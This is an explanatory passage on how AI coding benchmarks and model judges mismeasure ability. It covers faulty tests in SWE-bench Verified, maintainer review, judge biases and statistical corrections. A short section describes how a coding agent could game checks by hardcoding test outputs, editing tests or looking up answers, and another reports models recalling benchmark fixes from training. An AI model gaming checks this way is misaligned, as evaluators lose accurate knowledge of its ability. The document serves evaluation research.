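Now suppose that every list in the test has an odd number of items, such as 3, 1, 2. A function that sorts the list and returns the middle item passes, even though it is wrong for lists of even length. Given 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5.

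Tests that reject correct work lower the highest score that a model can honestly reach. If a share f of the tasks have such tests, a model that can really solve a share θ of the tasks scores

(1 − f)θ.

If 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have faulty tests that reject correct work, a perfect model scores 84%. A model that can solve 99% of tasks fails about 4 of the 420 sound tasks and all 80 faulty ones, so it scores 83.2%. A model that can solve 95% fails 21 sound tasks plus the 80, so it scores 79.8%. The better model makes about a fifth as many real mistakes, but a reader sees 84 failures against 101 and concludes that the two are close. The problem gets worse as models improve, because faulty tests cause a growing share of the failures.

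Tests that accept bad work raise scores instead and, like a lenient model judge, help weak models most.

### SWE-bench Verified

Both kinds of mistake can remain after a lot of expert checking. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to pass hidden tests, some of which come from the original human fix. To choose the 500, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, three developers to a problem, for about 5,100 reviews in all.

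In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

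The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't specify. For example, one task from the algebra library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

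The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark if the 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. That is still well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit looked at tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it would also have missed most tests that accept incorrect solutions.

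If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the top score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which seemed consistent with that limit. But on 1 September 2026, the ranking in *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and two other models above 96%. A model that scores 97.0% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, a good model may sometimes guess an unstated name from the project's conventions, or the models may have seen the original fixes in training.

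OpenAI has good evidence that this happened for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some of the tasks, each model could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description.

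Training on test questions distorts scores more when the tests are faulty, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the hidden names. In the example of 500 tasks, if the model that can solve 95% remembers the fixes for half of the 80 faulty tasks, its score rises from 79.8% to 87.8% and it overtakes the better model. OpenAI does not estimate how many points recall adds to real scores, so it is unknown how much of the 97% is skill.

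OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers using AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers found 249. The engineers were more likely to find tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which they considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Both benchmarks take their tests from the history of real projects. Programmers write such tests to check a particular fix, and have no reason to allow for every other correct solution.

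### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even sound tests can measure less than readers assume. A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified may not be able to close 60% of similar issue reports in a real project, where a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to make that decision. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing who had written what. Of the models' changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them.

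METR allows for this strictness by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. Merge rates were on average 34.9 points below test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote a change that maintainers would merge on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 0.68 comes from only 47 fixes, so it has a standard error of about 0.07. Changing it by that much in either direction gives a gap of between 20 and 27 points, so the gap is almost certainly real, though its size is uncertain.

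Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change did not solve the problem or broke something else, faults the tests had missed. How much of the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions counts as bias depends on what the score is for. A company deciding how much review its agents need has to count the complaints about style, but someone who only wants working code can ignore them.

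METR does not conclude that the models could not have done better, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers, but its tasks were much bigger. The human fixes changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

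METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the audit counted tests that would reject some correct solutions, while METR counted correct solutions that the tests had actually rejected. METR's count can be lower because code that fails a faulty test may be wrong anyway. The sample of 27 tasks is also too small to give a precise rate.

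### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the method in June, and Cognition kept most of it for version 2.0 in October. Maintainers write tasks based on their own projects, along with the criteria they would apply in a review. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before the maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

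Many of the criteria are ordinary program checks. Hidden tests run the code, commands check that it builds and follows the style rules, and limits on the files and lines changed catch edits that go beyond the task. A program also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail, since a test that passes there could not have caught the bug.

Other criteria need a language model. One model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose before the program runs them, so that a correct solution doesn't fail over a function name. Another model reads the change and judges its quality. A program therefore does only part of the checking in FrontierCode, and a model judge's mistakes can affect the scores.

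In one of its tasks, the agent has to send every warning message in a C++ project through a new function. For multi-line messages, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. The maintainer's criteria block the change because later edits to the function would affect only the first line of those messages. This requirement is less arbitrary than the pylint test, since the task description did ask for the function to be used for every warning.

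In Cognition's results for version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8%. Cognition also compared eight models' scores on the two versions. The scores spanned 28 points on version 2.0 and 11 points on version 1.1, so the newer version separates the models much better.

There is less evidence that FrontierCode is accurate. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as a reduction in wrongly accepted work and in another as a reduction in both kinds of mistake. Cognition also sells a product in this market. It keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to audit the tests as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". A blind review like METR's, with new maintainers and solutions that pass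 FrontierCode, would be the most direct test of whether the scores measure what Cognition intends.

### Reading transcripts and auditing the specification

A capable model may also find a way to pass a check without doing the task. A coding agent could write a program that only returns the expected outputs for the test inputs, edit the tests, or look up the answer. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the bug report, because it contains the human fix. FrontierCode requires the people who write its tasks to imitate a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass with a wrong solution. They then write a correct solution that looks unlike the reference and see whether it fails.

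Precautions like these stop the tricks that somebody has thought of. To find the rest, people have to read transcripts, the records of what the model did at each step. If a model passes 400 tasks and each transcript takes 15 minutes to read, that is 100 hours of skilled work for every model, and grading is no longer nearly free. If a reviewer instead spends 15 hours reading a random sample of 60 passing transcripts and finds no cheating, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of cheating among the passes is below about 5%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the reviewer has to read about 300 transcripts without finding any cheating, which takes 75 hours.

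Building the test is the larger expense. The first version of FrontierCode had 150 tasks, and maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each, or over 6,000 hours in total. Experts would need about as long to grade three models on GDPval, so FrontierCode saves expert time for anyone who tests more than a few models. SWE-bench Verified took its tasks and tests from existing projects, and OpenAI's audit later needed at least 828 more expert reviews to find faults that the first 5,100 had missed. Cognition's reviewers looked for such faults in advance, and often found subtle ones even in fixes that the projects had merged. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one in the real project.

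## The case for language models as graders

Fixed code cannot grade the quality of a memo's legal advice or an essay's argument. A language model can grade either in seconds, for very little money. If its grades are close enough to an expert's, an evaluator can test models on open-ended work almost as cheaply as on multiple-choice questions.

### How a model judge works

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a simple example. A model has to say where statisticians decided to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. A program builds the judge's prompt from an instruction to grade, the question, the model's answer, a rubric describing each score from 1 to 10, and the format for the reply. The judge writes a short justification and a score. An answer that only names the areas with the fewest bullet holes might get a 3, while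 one that also explains that aircraft hit in those areas often did not return might get a 9. The program then extracts the score from the reply and averages it with the others.

In single-score grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise grading, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A direct comparison can reveal small differences that a ten-point scale misses. But comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 comparisons per question, while scoring each model's answer takes ten grades. With either method, the evaluator can add a reference answer to the prompt.

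Language models have been used as graders since the early days of chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and had six chatbots answer them. OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The models used as judges are now obsolete, but the paper described the main biases that evaluators still check for.

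### RAND's comparison of five methods

RAND's study, published in April 2026, makes a strong case for model judges, and for using them simply. Dev and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the whole rubric, and the judge gives one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric, adding a role for the judge, decision rules and examples.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required point in a separate prompt, and a program adds up the points.
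- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights.
- **DSPy:** a software tool searches for the prompt that gives the lowest error on practice answers.

Dev and colleagues tried these methods with five models on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. The benchmarks contained 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, 70 records of agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, and 596 replies to harmful requests. They measured the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale. On the DNA task's scale of 0 to 6, for example, an error of 3.8% means the judge was off by about a quarter of a mark on average.

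The table gives the errors of GPT-4.1, non-experts, and older or smaller automatic graders. Not every method suited every benchmark.

| Grader | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List of items | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |
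| Non-expert humans | 15.9 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Older or smaller automatic grader | 28.6 | – | 12.9 | 34.6 |

The study's main result is that a single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 points compared with the weaker automatic graders in the last row. That reduction doesn't measure how close the judge came to experts. The remaining gap with experts was 4 to 13 points for GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 also compared favourably with non-experts, but the comparison involved only three people on each benchmark. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was lower than the non-experts' by 3 points on essays, which was statistically significant, and by 1.5 points on biology, which was not. On both benchmarks, a non-expert cost about 1,500 times as much as GPT-4.1. At a crowd-work website's rates of about $16 an hour, a non-expert would still have cost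 about 400 times as much on biology.

Dev and colleagues suggest two reasons the elaborate methods did worse. Metaprompting produced longer rubrics, and the extra detail may have acted as noise. Criteria decomposition and DSPy both tuned the grading on artificial answers, because expert-graded ones were scarce. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to deserve a particular score, and the researchers kept an answer only if a second model gave it the same score. These answers probably differed from real ones, so prompts and weights that worked on them failed on the benchmarks. On the DNA task, four of the five models had exactly the same error with DSPy, possibly because they all gave the same grades.

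Checking rubric items one at a time helped some smaller models. On the biology rubrics, which had up to 22 items, it cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26.3 to 15.5. GPT-4.1 could already handle the whole list in one prompt and gained nothing from splitting it.

The benchmarks were fairly easy to grade. School students wrote the essays, and Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, wrote the biology answers. The judges were probably grading work they could have improved on, so the study provides little evidence about how well a judge can grade a model better than itself.

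Newer judges have come close to experts on some harder material. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts graded models' attempts to find scientific laws. On each of three criteria, the judge's agreement with the experts was within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. For validity, the judge's kappa was 0.82, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91.

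### Biases in model judges

To measure order bias, an evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the answer shown first half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 judges using MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 deviated from half by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated prompts, so checking only its consistency would have missed the bias.

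A judge's order bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an order bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with the order in 908 pairs, and in 87% of those it chose whichever summary came second. In 2023, most judges with an order bias favoured the first answer.

Judges may also prefer longer answers. Zheng and colleagues padded lists in 23 answers by repeating the same points in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges. The correlation between extra length and the verdict was less than 0.011. But they used ordinary answers and a single prompt, so a model might still gain by deliberately padding its answers.

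The effect of style is harder to measure because style is often part of quality. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of whether judges favour their own writing. A judge's own answers may win often because they are better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared how a judge ranked its own answer with how other judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so most of it must come from the text. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount.

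Other studies found different sizes, and sometimes the opposite direction:

- In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Google's small Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a medical test with detailed rubrics. Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves.
- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) covers 20 models. Eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three did neither to any real extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest on itself.
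- In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families.
- The researchers behind *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked for family preference in answers from three models and found none.

An evaluator therefore cannot correct for self-preference with a standard figure, and has to measure it for the particular judge and task.

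### Remedies and what they cost

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and count a win only if it picks the same answer both times. This doubles the cost of grading. It prevents order from deciding a comparison, but inconsistent verdicts become ties, so a judge that always chose the second answer would produce only ties. In Norman and colleagues' study, the typical judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder test of factual correctness. Randomising the order instead costs nothing extra and favours neither model over many comparisons, although individual verdicts can still be wrong.

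Using several judges multiplies the cost by the number of judges. It dilutes a bias that only one judge has, but doesn't remove a bias that they all share. If one judge in three overrates a model from its own family by 11 points and the other two are neutral, the average is 3.7 points too high. The evaluator can remove this bias by leaving that judge out, but then different panels grade different models, and the evaluator has to adjust for how strict each judge is.

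Running one judge repeatedly helps less. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges changed some verdicts between identical runs, even at temperature zero. But the changes mostly cancelled out, so the same model won overall in all ten runs. The two models being compared differed clearly in quality, so repeated runs might matter more when the models are closer.

A judge can also abstain when it is unsure and pass the answer to an expert. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested this with seven models on three sets of students' science answers. When they asked a judge how confident it was, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 17 points on average. Asking for the grade five times and counting the votes gave an average difference of 23 points and cost five times as much.

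However, the judges were usually too confident. Most confidence scores were above 0.8, but the judges were right only about 70% to 78% of the time. If an evaluator needed 90% of the accepted grades to be right, the larger models would let them accept on average 31% of the grades on one set of answers, 17% on another and 4% on the third. Even in the best case, experts would have to grade the other 69%. At $100 a grade, that would come to $69,000 for a thousand answers, far more than extra judges would cost.

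### Why high agreement does not secure a correct ranking

Evaluators often justify a judge by citing its agreement rate with humans, but that figure can be misleading. According to Norman and colleagues, a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

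Most of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% agreement figure leaves out. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4's agreement with humans fell to 66%. There are three possible verdicts, so chance agreement is about a third, and 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but correcting for chance alone would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.78.

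Even a correctly calculated agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors raise or lower the score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. Suppose a judge and an expert each mark 100 answers right or wrong, and they agree on 85. The judge's score is 15 points too high if the other 15 are all wrong answers that it passed, and 15 points too low if they are all right answers that it failed.

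If the judge is too harsh on one model and too lenient on another, it can rank them wrongly even when the true gap is almost 30 points. To guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on both.

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) reports a smaller effect of this kind, using a judge to decide whether models had written a genuine follow-up to a conversation. When the larger GPT-5.4 mini replaced GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, the share of follow-ups judged genuine fell from 26.6% to 18.5%, although the two judges agreed 82% of the time. Rates for Qwen models stayed about the same or rose slightly, while those for gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 fell sharply.

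Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can completely reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and is graded against the judge's own answers, 80 of which are right. Models A, B and C get the same 80 questions right, plus 5, 10 and 15 of the other 20, respectively.

On the first 80 questions, all three models match the key and get full marks. On the other 20 the key is wrong, so a model loses a mark for each correct answer and gains one for each incorrect answer, because its incorrect answers are the same as the judge's.

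| Model | True score | Right on the last 20 | Wrong on the last 20 | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 5 | 15 | 95 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| C | 95 | 15 | 5 | 85 |

The judge's marks are correct 80% of the time for every model, but the best model still comes last because the judge's score is always 180 minus the true score. Each improvement in a model therefore lowers its score from the judge.

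This example assumes that the better models are right wherever the judge is right, and that each question has only one wrong answer. Dorner and colleagues also tried a less artificial case with MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They graded ten leading models using the answers of Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, as the key. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, but not completely reversed.

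A language model judge with a good rubric may recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced. If its errors are similar for every model it grades, its ranking of the models can be more accurate than its individual grades. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and an expert both graded 180 outputs from nine models. The correlation between their grades was 0.67 for individual outputs and 0.86 for the ranking of the models. Both figures are probably too high, because the expert could see the judge's scores while grading.

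### Estimating the judge's bias and the models' scores together

Dubois and colleagues propose a way to find out whether a judge's errors affect the ranking. They fit one statistical model to all the grades to estimate both how harsh each grader is and how good each language model is.

In their example, a researcher called Florence wants to choose between two language models, A and B. Each answers the same 50 questions, and both Florence and a judge grade all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The statistical model assumes that each grade comes from a hidden level of quality, φ:

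φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model.

Here "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The difference between the graders is therefore 2β₁, and the difference between the language models is 2β₂. A set of thresholds turns φ into a grade. If c is the threshold for a 7, the probability of getting a 7 or higher is

1 / (1 + e^(c − φ)).

The analysis of Florence's simulated data finds that the judge is harsher than she is and that A is better than B. The effect on grades can be illustrated with round numbers, β₀ = 0, β₁ = −0.5, β₂ = 0.4 and c = 0. When Florence grades A, φ = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the probability of a 7 or higher is 71%. The other combinations work the same way.

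| Grader | A gets 7 or higher | B gets 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 71% | 52% |
| Judge | 48% | 29% |

Both graders scored A higher than B, so the judge's harshness doesn't change the ranking as long as it grades both models. But if the judge had graded only A and Florence only B, the worse model, B, would have scored higher, with 52% against 48%.

Florence tests for self-preference by adding a second judge from B's family and a term for each combination of grader and model. If A's judge is unusually generous to A, the term for that combination will be high. In the simulation, the estimates suggested self-preference, but their uncertainty ranges partly overlapped, so Florence would need more data to be sure.

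The method can also show why graders disagree. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which normally suggests that the grades are useless. But most of the disagreement came from a constant difference in harshness between graders, and removing it raised alpha substantially. Low agreement therefore doesn't always harm a ranking, and grades can be seriously wrong even when graders agree.

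The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the approach also works for pass-or-fail grades and counts of mistakes, and the code is freely available. The examples use simulated data, so they don't show how biased real judges are. The evaluator also needs human grades for some answers from every model. Without them, the evaluator would mistake a preference that all the judges share for a real difference in quality.

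### New tasks and new models

A model that grades well on one task may grade badly on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human graders on the 20 datasets of JUDGE-BENCH. When GPT-4o decided which of two answers followed an instruction, its agreement with humans had a kappa of 0.84. When the wrong answers were deliberately misleading, kappa fell to 0.58. On one dataset about the safety of conversations, kappa was −0.24, worse than chance.

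On the datasets with graded scores, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on superficial features. The models also matched human graders better on text written by people than on machine-generated text, and most evaluators need to grade the machine-generated kind.

Judges have improved since then. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.31, GPT-5.4's was 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.88. Some judges still do much better on one test than another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the top on both. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge against experts on each new kind of task.

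Careful sampling can reduce the number of expert grades needed for that check. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) first have several other models grade every answer. They then draw 20 random samples and pick the one on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Experts grade only that sample. On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer expert grades than random sampling to estimate the judge's reliability equally well. The method works only if samples that are typical of the judge's agreement with other models are also typical of its agreement with experts.

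A judge can become less accurate when it grades a new generation of models, even if the task stays the same. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o's ratings of English-to-German translations had a correlation with human ratings of 0.63 for translations from 2020 and 0.22 for those from 2023. Better translations may leave smaller differences for a judge to detect, although the two datasets could differ in other ways. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It trained judges on answers from one generation of models, and most of them had trouble with answers from newer models but did fairly well with answers from older ones.

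It is hard to recheck a judge on new models because good models make few mistakes. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), researchers tested their judge on 105 responses from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. One question was whether each response gave a faithful description, and the judge answered yes every time. It therefore agreed with the researchers on 102 of the 105 responses but missed all three unfaithful ones, and its kappa was zero.

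A larger sample would better test whether the judge can find mistakes, but it would be expensive. If about 3% of responses contain a mistake, experts have to grade around 1,000 responses to find 30, which costs $100,000 at $100 a grade. If the next model makes mistakes in only 1% of its responses, finding 30 costs $300,000.

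## Correcting machine grades with a small sample of expert grades

A team can use a judge without first showing that it is accurate. The judge grades every answer, experts grade a small random sample of the same answers, and the team uses that sample to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Because the judge's many grades reduce the variance, the team pays for a few hundred expert grades instead of thousands. How much this saves depends on how well the judge's grades predict the experts'.

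### How the correction works

Suppose a model has answered 10,200 questions and a judge has graded all the answers. Experts grade 200 of them, chosen at random, and pass 136, or 68%. The judge passed 141 of the same 200, or 70.5%, so its pass rate on this sample was 2.5 points too high. It passed 72% of the other 10,000 answers, and subtracting 2.5 points gives a corrected score of 69.5%.

In symbols, let E be the experts' average on the sample, J the judge's average on the sample, and J′ the judge's average on the other answers. The corrected score is

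J′ + (E − J).

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Because the sample is random, J and J′ have the same long-run average, so they cancel out and leave the long-run average of E, which is the true score. For this to work, the team has to choose the sample at random rather than send the experts whichever answers look odd. It also can't use the sample to tune the judge's prompt, and the experts' grades have to be right on average.

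Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023. Dorner and colleagues point out that Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already proposed an essentially equivalent method for language tasks in 2018. With the automatic metrics of that time, the method made expert grades only about 10% more efficient.

The correction adds some noise of its own, because E − J comes from only 200 answers. A second version of the formula has a weight, λ, that limits this noise:

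E + λ(J′ − J).

With λ = 1, this is the same formula as before. Written this way, it uses the judge's grades only to check whether the sample was typical. In the example, the judge's pass rate was 1.5 points higher on the other answers than on the sample, so the sample was probably a little harder than the rest, and the experts' 68% is probably a little low. The weight λ sets how much of the 1.5 points to add to the 68%. With λ = 0, the team ignores the judge. Any λ chosen in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, because J′ − J is zero on average. The best λ for this judge is 0.625, as shown below, which gives a score of 68.9%.

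### The ceiling on the gain

To find the best λ, suppose that the judge grades so many answers that J′ has almost no variance. Let V be the variance of a single expert grade, W the variance of a single judge grade, and C the covariance between the two, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With n expert grades, the variance of the corrected score is

(V − 2λC + λ²W)/n.

This is smallest when λ = C/W. Substituting that value gives

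(V/n)(1 − ρ²),

where ρ = C/√(VW) is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. Without a judge, the variance would be V/n. The judge therefore makes each expert grade worth

1/(1 − ρ²)

grades. Dorner and colleagues call this ratio the sample efficiency factor. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn it into a rule of thumb: the share of expert grades that a team saves is about ρ². A judge with ρ² = 0.5 saves half of them.

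Dorner and colleagues prove that with pass-or-fail grades and a random sample, no unbiased method that uses only the two sets of grades can exceed this ceiling.

Suppose the model's true score is 70%, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. Out of 100 answers, 70 are good, and the judge passes 63 of them. The other 30 are bad, and the judge fails 21 and passes 9. The judge and the experts therefore agree on 63 + 21 = 84 answers, and the judge passes 63 + 9 = 72.

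The covariance is the share of answers that both pass, minus the product of the two pass rates: C = 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.126. The variances are V = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and W = 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The best weight is therefore λ = 0.126/0.2016 = 0.625, and

ρ² = 0.126²/(0.21 × 0.2016) = 0.375.

The sample efficiency factor is 1/0.625 = 1.6, so 200 expert grades combined with the judge's grades give an estimate as precise as 320 expert grades alone. A judge that agrees with experts 84% of the time therefore reduces the number of expert grades the team needs by three eighths. With λ = 1, the 200 grades would be equivalent to only 263.

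The standard error falls from 3.2 points to 2.6. The uncorrected judge would be off by 2 points here, so its score would be closer to the true value. But without expert grades, the team can't know whether the judge is off by 2 points or 20.

The gain also depends on how many extra answers the judge grades. If the judge alone grades N extra answers, ρ² in the formula becomes ρ² × N/(N + n). In the example, 1,000 extra answers give the 200 expert grades the precision of 291, and 10,000 extra answers raise that to 316. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) simulated a much better judge, with ρ = 0.9. Adding 1,000 judge grades to 500 expert grades gave the precision of about 1,100 expert grades. With unlimited judge grades, the formula gives about 2,600.

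### Why the saving stops at half for the best models

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to frontier models. Suppose grades are pass or fail, experts grade a random sample, and the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

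The last condition is meant to describe a judge that is no better at grading than the model is at the task. If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader that passes every answer without reading it agrees with the experts 90% of the time. The theorem therefore covers judges that agree with the experts no more often than this grader does.

Such a judge can still be useful if it makes the right kind of mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The rubber stamp makes 100 mistakes and gives no information. The most useful judge with 100 mistakes fails all 100 wrong answers, along with 100 right ones. Half the answers it fails are wrong, and all the answers it passes are right. This judge has ρ² = 0.44 and a sample efficiency factor of 1.8. As the model being graded improves, the factor for this kind of judge approaches 2 but never reaches it.

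Real judges also miss some wrong answers, so they do worse. The table shows results for four models with the judge from the worked example, which passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones.

| Model's true score | Judge's score | Agreement with experts | ρ² | 200 expert grades do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 0.375 | 320 |
| 70% | 72% | 84% | 0.375 | 320 |
| 90% | 84% | 88% | 0.241 | 264 |
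| 95% | 87% | 89% | 0.151 | 236 |

The theorem applies only to the two best models, but the gain is less than a factor of two for all four. The judge agrees with the experts most often on the best model, where it saves the least expert grading. A judge can agree with the experts often and still save no expert grading. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge fails one answer in 20 at random, the two sets of grades agree 90.5% of the time and the judge's score is unbiased, but ρ is zero.

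Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on models that are now obsolete. On MMLU, with leading models' answers as the answer key, the factor stayed below two except when those models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. A judge that gives a probability instead of a verdict did somewhat better on MMLU. With Llama-3.1 405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models of about the same ability or better.

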